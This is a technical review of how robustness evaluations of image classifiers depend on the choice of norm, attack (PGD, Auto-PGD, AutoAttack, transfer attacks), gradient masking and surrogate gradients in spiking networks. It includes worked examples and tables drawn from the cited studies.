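# How the choice of model, attack and perturbation biases tests of adversarial robustness

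## What a robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to mislead it. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to make an ordinary classifier mislabel a picture it would otherwise get right. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the term "adversarial example" to work by Szegedy and colleagues around 2014, although researchers were already fooling spam filters with edited e-mails in 2004.

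To test a model, a tester takes a set of pictures, perturbs each one within some limit, and counts how often the model mislabels them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives different reasons for doing this. Some testers expect real attackers, and some want to know the worst case, which random trials rarely find. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure. Others use the test to gauge how far machine vision still is from human vision. In each case the result is a percentage that depends not only on the model but also on how the tester searched for failures and which changes the tester allowed.

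### What counts as a failure

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe three definitions of an adversarial example used in the literature. Suppose someone edits a handwritten 3 until it is an 8, and the classifier answers "8". This is an adversarial example under the "prediction change" definition, because the answer has changed. It is also one under the "corrupted instance" definition, because the answer differs from the original image's true label. It is not one under the "error region" definition, because "8" is the correct label for the edited image. For small perturbations and accurate classifiers, the three definitions nearly coincide. From here on, an adversarial example always keeps its true class, so the edited 8 does not count.

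A test also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute (an attacker who may change the whole image can always succeed). Attackers must also keep to the threat model. If the designers of a defence claim that it withstands perturbations up to a certain size, a larger perturbation that fools it may be interesting, but it does not refute the claim.

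A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. The attacker usually computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each input value most increases the model's error. They then change the input slightly in that direction and repeat the process.

A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be its confidence in every class or just the winning label, and has to learn by trial which changes help. Carlini and colleagues write that on common image benchmarks, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries.

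In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model, called the surrogate, and tries them on the target. This often works even when the two models differ in architecture and training data. Transfer attacks are especially useful against models with gradient masking, which makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

### Four ways to measure a change

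A robustness test needs a number to define a "slight" change, and this usually comes from a norm, a rule that gives a whole perturbation a single size. Much of the evidence on robustness tests comes from CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes as 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255.

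Write δ for the perturbation, the list of 3,072 differences between the new image and the old. The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Both are cases of one formula,

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with p = 1 and p = 2. The L∞ norm is what the formula approaches as p grows without limit, namely the largest single difference. The L0 norm simply counts changed elements, and for images the count here is of pixels. The sizes of three simple perturbations, in steps of the 0–255 scale (except L0), come out as follows.

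| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L0 (pixels) | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 765 | 442 | 255 |
| Every value moves by 1 step | 1,024 | 3,072 | 55 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 1,024 | 24,576 | 443 | 8 |

In the L2 column, a single glaring dot and a faint shift across the entire picture have almost the same Euclidean length, though they look nothing alike and L0 and L∞ rank them in opposite orders. An L0 limit lets an attacker change a few pixels by any amount, while an L∞ limit allows changes to every pixel, but only slight ones. L1 and L2 limits allow a mixture of large and small changes.

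The largest perturbation that a test allows is its budget, written ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In steps of 1/255, these budgets are 8 and 127.5. The perturbation in the table's last row just fits the L∞ budget but is about three and a half times the L2 budget. A change of 100 steps to one colour value of one pixel fits the L2 budget but far exceeds the L∞ budget. A model's scores under different norms therefore measure its robustness to different sets of perturbations.

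### The search and the score

With a norm and a budget in hand, an attack is a constrained optimisation problem. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, write the untargeted form as

$$\min_{\delta}\; F_C(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le \varepsilon,$$

where x is the original image and F_C is the model's confidence in the correct class C. (They write *th*, for threshold, where most others write ε.) For a targeted attack one maximises the confidence in the chosen wrong class instead. The constraint stands in for the judgement that a person would still see the same thing. And the objective is a stand-in too: pushing the confidence in "cat" down from 0.95 to 0.55 is progress for the search, but "cat" still wins and the attack has so far failed.

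One can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest perturbation that produces any error at all. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build their tests on this minimum-norm form,

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne y,$$

where f gives the winning label and y is the true one. Its convenience is that a single distance per image settles the matter for every budget, since an image whose nearest known adversarial example lies 5 steps away fails at 8 and survives at 3.

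The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of images. Because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, an image that the model misclassifies without any attack also counts against it.

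Attack success rate measures how often an attack makes the model misclassify an image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy against that attack equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the success rate. If a model has 90% ordinary accuracy and the attack's success rate is 40%, its robust accuracy is 54%. Dividing by all images instead would give a success rate of 36% for the same test, so it is worth checking the denominator before comparing two papers.

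"Adversarial accuracy" has opposite meanings in different papers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it as a synonym for robust accuracy, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise use it for the share of images still classified correctly after the attack. Kotyan and Vargas, however, use it for the attack's success rate. An adversarial accuracy of 90% therefore indicates a robust model in the first two papers and a vulnerable one in the third.

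### Why the measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over all perturbations within the budget, which are too many to test one by one. Under the L∞ budget of 8 steps, a colour value away from the ends of its range can stay the same or move up to eight steps in either direction, which gives 17 settings. An image with 3,072 such values has roughly 10^3,780 possible versions. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

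An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the search missed it. Testers count unbroken images as robust, so every miss raises the score, and the measured robustness is an upper bound on the true value. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also stress this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, noting that a stronger attack that nobody has discovered yet could lower the measured value further.

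Suppose a model correctly classifies ten unperturbed images. A weak attack makes it misclassify three of them, so the tester reports a robust accuracy of 70%. A stronger attack with the same perturbation budget makes the same model misclassify seven, and the figure falls to 30%. The 70% accurately measured the model's performance against the weak attack, but it overstated the model's robustness by at least 40 percentage points. The 30% may also be too high, because nobody has shown that the model classifies the other three correctly under every attack within that budget.

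The two attacks may also have broken different images. If the strong attack's seven images include only two of the weak attack's three, the attacks together broke eight, and the best available bound on robust accuracy is 20%. This is why Carlini and colleagues tell testers to take the worst result for each image, rather than average the results of each attack and report the worst average.

On a second model, B, the weak attack breaks five of the same ten images, and the strong attack breaks only those five. Under the weak attack, A scores 70% and B scores 50%. Under the strong attack, A drops to 30% and B stays at 50%. Measured scores are upper bounds that can be loose for one model and tight for another, so a ranking based on them may not match the true ranking. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also makes this point. Scionis and colleagues observe that one cannot tell from a single high score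 whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. In the case where eight of A's ten images are broken, certifying one of the two survivors would put A's true robust accuracy on the ten between 10% and 20%. Croce and colleagues leave certificates off their leaderboard because certificates often understate robustness badly, particularly for models not trained for certification.

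The upper-bound argument holds only if each successful attack is genuine. If an attack distorts an image so much that no person could identify it either, a wrong label proves nothing about the model, and counting it as a success may push the score below the true value.

### The four problems of Kotyan and Vargas

Kotyan and Vargas (2019) listed that condition in a preprint as one of four problems that an assessment of robustness has to solve: model dependence, insufficient evaluation, false adversarial samples and perturbation-dependent results. In the version that PLOS ONE published three years later, they checked 33 earlier papers against the list and judged that each had at least one of the problems.

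They use *model dependence* narrowly, to mean that a test relies on features that only some classifiers have. Most attacks are white-box and need features such as gradients, which a neural network has but a logic-based or evolutionary hybrid may lack. A test built on gradients therefore cannot compare the two kinds of classifier. They propose a model-agnostic test, which uses only inputs and outputs. This report uses *model dependence* more broadly, to include results that vary with the model's form (a neural network may have gradients that are useless to an attacker) or with the surrogate in a transfer attack.

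Attacks come in many variants, each with its own bias, and they differ most by the norm they work under. Running only one kind is *insufficient evaluation*, because it can miss what another kind would find. Kotyan and Vargas ask for "few but sufficient tests" rather than every attack on every model, and they settle on one L0 attack and one L∞ attack.

*False adversarial samples* are altered images that even a human cannot recognise. They can be found only by eye, which makes the evaluation error-prone. Kotyan and Vargas blame the L1 and L2 norms, which limit the total amount of change but not how it spreads over the image. As a counter-example, they show an unrecognisable image with an L2 distance of only 356 from its original. They compare this with 765, which they give as the L2 size of the largest possible one-pixel change. That figure is actually the L1 size (three colours times 255),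 and the L2 size is about 442, as in the table above. The example still holds because 356 is below both.

On the 0-to-1 scale, 356 steps is about 1.4, nearly three times the L2 budget on RobustBench, so the example is stronger evidence against large L2 budgets than against the L2 norm itself. A large L∞ budget causes the same problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that L∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable and that 0.5 can turn any image solid grey. Kotyan and Vargas themselves claim protection only for low L0 and L∞ limits.

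*Perturbation-dependent results* are scores that change with the amount of perturbation. Attacks generally succeed more often with a larger budget, but their success rate rises faster for some networks than for others. Comparing one model at 4 steps with another at 8 is unfair. Comparing both at 8 is fair, but it can hide a different ranking at 4. Kotyan and Vargas therefore compare models at several fixed budgets, which they call robustness levels, and never compare scores from different levels.

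## How the result depends on the model

Imagine a classifier that receives a single number x, the brightness of a picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and answers "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" from 0.5 upwards. There are two ways to build it. Model A uses a step, so its confidence in "bright" is 0 for every x below 0.5 and 1 for every other x. Model B uses a smooth curve,

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}},$$

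and answers "bright" whenever p is at least 0.5. A and B give the same answer to every possible input, so they are equally robust.

A gradient attack on each model starts at x = 0.48, with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01. B's confidence in "bright" is 0.40 there and its curve has a slope of 4.8, so the attack increases x and reaches 0.51 after three steps, where B wrongly answers "bright". A's slope at 0.48 is exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to move in and fails. On this one picture, the tester measures a robust accuracy of 0% for B and 100% for A, although the decision boundary is 0.02 away in both models.

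A's perfect score comes from gradient masking, which also occurs in real models. Transfer attacks avoid this problem, but their success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the model under test.

### How a model loses its gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three kinds of useless gradient. They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that a defence's design necessarily causes.

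A gradient is *shattered* when a step, a rounding operation or numerical instability in the model makes it undefined or points it the wrong way. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they studied, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value from 0.61 to 0.69 becomes 1111110000. The classifier's output is therefore flat within that range, like model A's.

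A *stochastic gradient* changes from one run to the next because the model makes random choices. One defence resized each picture to a random size and padded it with a random border before classifying it. A perturbation tuned to one size and border may have no effect with another.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* come from long chains of computation, because the gradient of a chain is the product of the slopes of its links. If 50 links each have a slope of 1/2, the gradient is about 10^-15, and if each has a slope of 2, it is about 10^15. Neither gradient is much use for choosing an attack's next step. Defences that repeatedly process an image to clean it before classifying it often have this problem.

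Each kind has a remedy. For a step, the attacker runs the real model forwards to get its answer, but replaces the step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. In the toy example, the attacker uses B's slope to attack A, reaches 0.51, and A fails too. For a random model, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs (ten were enough for one defence). For a long loop, the attacker can again substitute a smooth function, or can rewrite the input in a form that the loop leaves unchanged and take the gradient with respect to that form.

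Athalye and colleagues tried these remedies on the defenses in nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The table gives four results, all for an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. *Adversarial training*, which appears in one row, means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly.

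| Defence | Kind of gradient | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the picture with a generative model) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The two papers that did not rely on masking both used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not undercut their claims. The better of the two defences kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had appeared to reach 80%, but its accuracy fell to 30% under the new attacks, below that of adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues only partially broke the seventh defence, which kept 55% accuracy. They attribute that remaining accuracy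 to imperfections in how the defence worked in practice rather than to its underlying idea.

Masking also occurs in networks without a designed defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found gradients of zero in two such networks trained on voting data. The networks were often so confident that their outputs were exactly 1 and 0, and the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic reduced the gradient to zero. A modified loss function restored it. The tester's software can also produce wrong gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature synthesis, cites work showing that the usual code does this for defences that clean images with a diffusion model.

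### Warning signs, and why they miss cases

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for want of a gradient.

- A single-step attack beats one that takes many steps. The longer attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
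- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more draws around an image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget brings no more successes.

Model A shows the last three. A random draw between 0.45 and 0.51 crosses the model's decision boundary about one time in six. The gradient attack doesn't move the input at all, however large the perturbation budget.

Real models rarely show such clear signs of gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case. A model can partly mask its gradient, which weakens an attack without stopping it. The weakened attack still does better with more steps and a larger budget, as a sound attack would, and it may still beat a mediocre black-box attack. Random sampling is a weak check on real images because adversarial examples can be far too rare for 100,000 draws to hit one.

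Attacks can also fail for reasons other than masking. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each attack raised the loss, which gradient attacks are designed to increase. Some failed attacks raised the loss at least as much as successful ones. In the ten most extreme failures, the network's confidence was spread over many wrong classes, and none overtook the correct class.

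The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the confidence in the correct class, so it can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Suppose there are three classes. If the correct class has confidence 0.40 and the two others 0.30 each, the loss is 0.92 and the answer is right. If the correct class has 0.45 and one other has 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the answer is wrong. An attack that climbs towards the higher loss ends up where the answer is still right, and so it fails. Xia and colleagues call these cases gradient traps. The gradients in them are usable, so an attack can search badly even when a tester has ruled out gradient masking.

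People who propose new defences nevertheless treat the warning signs as a checklist. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks its defence for three expected properties and cites them as evidence against obfuscated gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which tests an object detector, relies especially on one sign. White-box attacks disrupted the detector severely and transfer attacks had almost no effect, which is the opposite of what masking should produce. But transfer attacks were its only black-box test, and they can also fail because the surrogate model is a poor match for the detector. The study has other evidence that the detector's gradients carry information, and it leaves a full adaptive evaluation, with attacks built for this detector, to later work.

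A more direct check is to replace the suspect gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and restores each picture before classifying it. The attack performed about as well with noise as with the computed gradient, so the gradient had contained almost no information useful to the attack.

### Models whose gradients are always approximate

Every neuron in a spiking neural network contains a step like model A's. The neuron adds up its inputs in an internal value, the membrane potential, and sends a spike (a 1) when the potential reaches a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Engineers are interested in these networks because they use little energy on suitable chips. But the true slope of a spike is zero on both sides of the threshold, so training and attacks alike have to put a smooth hump in its place. (The field calls the hump a surrogate gradient, which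 has nothing to do with the surrogate model in a transfer attack.) One common choice is

$$g(u)=\frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]},$$

where u is the distance of the potential from the threshold and α sets how sharp the hump is. With α = 2, the slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.29 at a distance of 0.5. With α = 20, it is 10 at the threshold and only 0.04 at that distance. The sharp hump is closer to a real step, but it leaves most neurons with hardly any gradient. The flat one gives every neuron a gradient, which may misstate how the loss really changes.

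To attack a spiking neural network using gradients, the attacker has to choose a surrogate gradient, a hump-shaped function that stands in for the derivative of the spike. This choice can change the result greatly. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) attacked one trained network, which had 94.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a single gradient step at a budget of 8/255. The attack success rate ranged from 27% to 80% across six surrogates. Testers commonly use the surrogate the network was trained with, which gave 52%. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) calls this practice naive and tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds. Testers also can't rely on one surrogate being best in every test, because *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven and found that the worst one varied from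 experiment to experiment.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, show how the gradient approximation used in an attack affects a comparison between models. They gave networks with different kinds of spiking neuron the same adversarial training, then attacked them using several approximations. HART is an earlier approximation, derived from the dynamics of one kind of neuron. ASSG, their own, adjusts the sharpness for each neuron during the attack, using a sharp hump for neurons that stay near their threshold and a flat one for those that stay far from it. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with the same search method throughout.

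| Neuron | Ordinary accuracy | Success with HART | Success with the training hump | Success with ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF-2 | 79.7% | 73.5% | 73.2% | 82.4% |
| IF | 77.2% | 65.2% | 76.5% | 90.5% |
| PSN | 77.4% | 43.4% | 78.6% | 98.6% |

The PSN network looks by far the most robust of the three under HART, but ASSG reverses the whole order and makes it look the least robust. The PSN neuron has no fixed threshold or reset, so an approximation built around those features fits it poorly, and the poor fit makes the network look robust.

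The order of the networks under ASSG may not be final. Success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, and a better attack on the LIF-2 network could close the gap. Rankings of approximations have changed before. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* proposed its own hump, which beat the training hump in most of its tests, but Wang and colleagues found it weaker on all three networks in the table. They suspect that the earlier comparisons stopped too soon, after ten steps.

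We should therefore be cautious about calling spiking networks naturally robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that some undefended SEW-ResNets, a type of spiking network, resist attack about as well as leading defences, and suggests that sparse gradients are the reason. But sparse gradients would make gradient attacks do badly even if adversarial examples were plentiful. The three networks in the table are also SEW-ResNets, and despite their adversarial training, attacks on them succeeded 82% to 99% of the time when the approximation suited the network.

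### Why the choice of surrogate matters

A transfer attack takes its gradient from a surrogate instead of the model being tested. Many testers use this method to build one set of adversarial examples, then run every model on it. The set is hardest for the models most like the surrogate, so the comparison is not neutral even though every model is tested on the same images.

Adversarial examples built against one model can make equally robust models appear to differ, because the result depends on how closely each model's decision boundary aligns with that of the source model. Suppose three models classify a picture correctly, and each has a straight decision boundary at an L2 distance of 0.10 from it. The three are equally robust near this picture. An attacker crosses the first model's boundary with a perturbation of length 0.12 pointing straight at it. If the second model's boundary is at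 an angle of 20° to the first, the same perturbation moves the picture 0.12 × cos 20° ≈ 0.113 towards it, so the second model fails too. If the third model's boundary is at 60° to the first, the perturbation moves the picture only 0.06 towards it, so the third model passes.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the effect on a large scale. They collected 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet (a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes) from RobustBench, along with 98 undefended models. Nine of these 190 models did not work with every attack, and 18 served as surrogates. That left 66 defended and 12 undefended targets for CIFAR-10, and 17 defended and 68 undefended targets for ImageNet.

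They ran nine transfer attacks under the L∞ norm, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each attack used undefended surrogates and then three defended ones. To choose the defended surrogates, they ranked the defended models by accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, in the white-box setting, and took the least robust, the median and the most robust. The table shows the targets' average loss of accuracy across the nine attacks, in percentage points.

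| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Defended, least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Defended, median | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Transfer attacks did more damage when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended surrogates did 49 points more damage than the best defended one. Against defended models the differences were smaller in points, but a defended surrogate did about three times the damage of an undefended one on CIFAR-10 and at least twice the damage on ImageNet. With VNI-FGSM, the strongest attack on defended CIFAR-10 models, switching from an undefended surrogate to the median defended one raised the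 damage from 3.4 to 17.2 points. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, and Fenaux and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks badly underestimated transfer attacks on defended models.

The choice of surrogate can change which group of models appears more robust. With the attack PGN and undefended surrogates, undefended CIFAR-10 targets kept 4.6% accuracy and defended ones 84.0%. With the same attack and the median defended surrogate, the undefended targets kept 74.5% and the defended ones 71.7%. The second test alone would suggest that the defences slightly reduced robustness. The undefended models came out ahead in that test partly because they started with a higher average ordinary accuracy, 94.0% against 87.7%.

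A few attacks do not fit the pattern. Two of the weakest, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models with undefended surrogates than with defended surrogates of median or highest robustness. Another attack, LGV, lowered the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 models by 89.5 points even with the most robust surrogate. LGV first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, and Fenaux and colleagues think this may undo the surrogate's defence, leaving it undefended like the target.

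Whether a surrogate has a defence seems to matter much more than how robust the defended surrogate is. Fenaux and colleagues tested this with ten more CIFAR-10 surrogates, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and found correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of that size could be chance or a real but moderate effect. "Defended" is also a broad category, and the study does not separate the effect of a shared defence from that of a shared architecture.

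These results weaken one of the warning signs, that a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues detected the flaw in thermometer encoding this way: adversarial examples from an adversarially trained surrogate cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%. If they had used an undefended surrogate, the transfer attack might well have done less damage than the white-box attack.

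### Comparing models of different kinds

Running the identical attack on a smooth network and a spiking one favours whichever model the attack suits less. A fair comparison requires the tester to search equally hard for adversarial examples on each model. For the spiking network, this means trying several approximations of the gradient, and for a defended model, it means using transfer attacks from defended surrogates. Both also need a search that uses no gradient, and an image should count as broken if any attack breaks it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) takes this approach to its own partly discrete model. It attacks through a smoothed version of the model, adds Square Attack (a black-box attack based on random search), and reports the lowest accuracy that any attack produced.

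The model-agnostic test of Kotyan and Vargas doesn't use gradients, but some models may still be harder to search than others. Most black-box attacks that use confidences search for small changes that lower the confidence in the correct class. Model B's confidence falls a little with every step towards the boundary, but Model A's stays the same until the input crosses it, so an attack on Model A can only try changes at random. This works in one dimension, but usually not with 3,072 colour values.

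Suppose a smooth network classifies 50% of the test images correctly and a spiking network 60%, each under the strongest attacks known for its kind. Attacks on spiking networks are still improving quickly, so the next one could erase the ten-point lead. We could be sure that the spiking network is more robust only if it were certified on more than 50% of the images.

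## How the result depends on the attack

Some defences combine several networks and train them to spread their errors over different wrong classes, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. The designers of one such defence reported a robust accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ budget of 0.01. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the same trained networks under the same norm and budget, and reduced the accuracy to zero by improving the attack one piece at a time.

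| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As first published: 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A second, different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The second attack repeated a few times | 0% |

Ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, can move an image to the edge of the allowed region only if every step goes in the same direction. Tripling the step size removed 22 of the 48 points. Adding steps beyond 250 made no difference, so the attack had converged, but three runs still failed on some images. The second attack succeeded on those images by starting from a misclassified image far from the original and moving along the decision boundary towards the original.

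### Projected gradient descent

The first attack in the table is projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular white-box attack. It starts at the original image, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one update for a set number of steps:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\big).$$

L is the loss, a function that should be large when the model is wrong about the true label y. The attack raises a colour value by the step size α where the gradient is positive and lowers it by α where the gradient is negative. These steps are meant to increase the loss, despite the word "descent" in the attack's name. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

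For example, an attack with a budget of 8 and a step size of 3 might start from colour values of 100, 200 and 3 on the 0–255 scale. If the gradient stays positive for the first value and negative for the other two, the values after one step are 103, 197 and 0. After two steps they are 106, 194 and 0, with the third unchanged because a colour value can't go below zero. The third step would move the first two to 109 and 191, but the budget limits them to 108 and 192. After that, the values change only if the gradient changes sign.

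The formula uses only the sign of the gradient because an L∞ budget lets every value change by the full amount, and the loss rises fastest when they all do. Under an L2 budget, the attack instead scales the whole gradient to a fixed length. In both cases, the step size doesn't depend on the size of the raw gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller when a network is confident than when it is unsure. In one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the designers had written their own PGD and left out the sign, so the attack hardly changed the input when the network was confident. At a budget of 0.1, it succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and 32% with another. Those two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other, and the gap led Tramèr and colleagues to the error.

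### The loss and the step size

Most testers use the cross-entropy loss. Xia and colleagues showed with their gradient traps that this loss can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. It is also sensitive to the scale of the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class. The network turns the logits into confidences, each proportional to e raised to the logit. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the predicted class, but it pushes that class's confidence towards 1 and the cross-entropy gradient towards zero.

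In one defence, the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the wrong classes had confidences of about 10^-87, which the computer rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the measured accuracy from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by finding the nearest of ten fixed points, one for each class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore replaced the cross-entropy loss with the distance to a wrong class's point, which lowered the accuracy to below 0.5%.

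Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the other two classes have logits of 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has the largest logit, so unlike cross-entropy, it can't be higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one.

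One CIFAR-10 network had 81.3% accuracy without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 79.7% under an attack using the cross-entropy loss, and to 44.5% under one using the DLR loss with five random restarts. Most networks are less sensitive to the choice of loss. Across 43 networks, the best ordinary version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR.

The result also depends on the step size. Large steps explore the allowed region but overshoot peaks in the loss, while small steps settle on the nearest peak. With a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising, so an attack with 1,000 steps is hardly stronger than one with 100. Croce and Hein's variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and halves it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step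 size and restarts from the best image found if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved then.

Replacing ordinary PGD with Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy from 50.5% to 48.5% with the DLR loss, and from 54.8% to 54.0% with cross-entropy. The choice of loss therefore affected the average more than the step-size rule did. Auto-PGD was less effective than ordinary PGD on a minority of networks, mainly ones with gradient masking, where very large fixed steps worked best.

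### AutoAttack

Any of these choices can make an evaluation go wrong, and the designers of a defence have little incentive to keep looking for a better attack. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package with every setting fixed in advance, so the tester supplies only the model, the norm and the budget.

| Part | How it searches | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
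| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Climbs the usual loss for 100 steps | A badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores | Logits whose scale flattens the cross-entropy gradient |
| Targeted FAB | Treats the boundary between two classes as flat and looks for the closest point across it | A loss with a useless gradient, because FAB uses the gradients of the logits |
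| Square Attack | Tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that help | The lack of any useful gradient |

Three of the four attacks that Croce and Hein compared did far worse than the best of the four on at least one model. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the black-box Square Attack beat the three white-box attacks on nearly every network.

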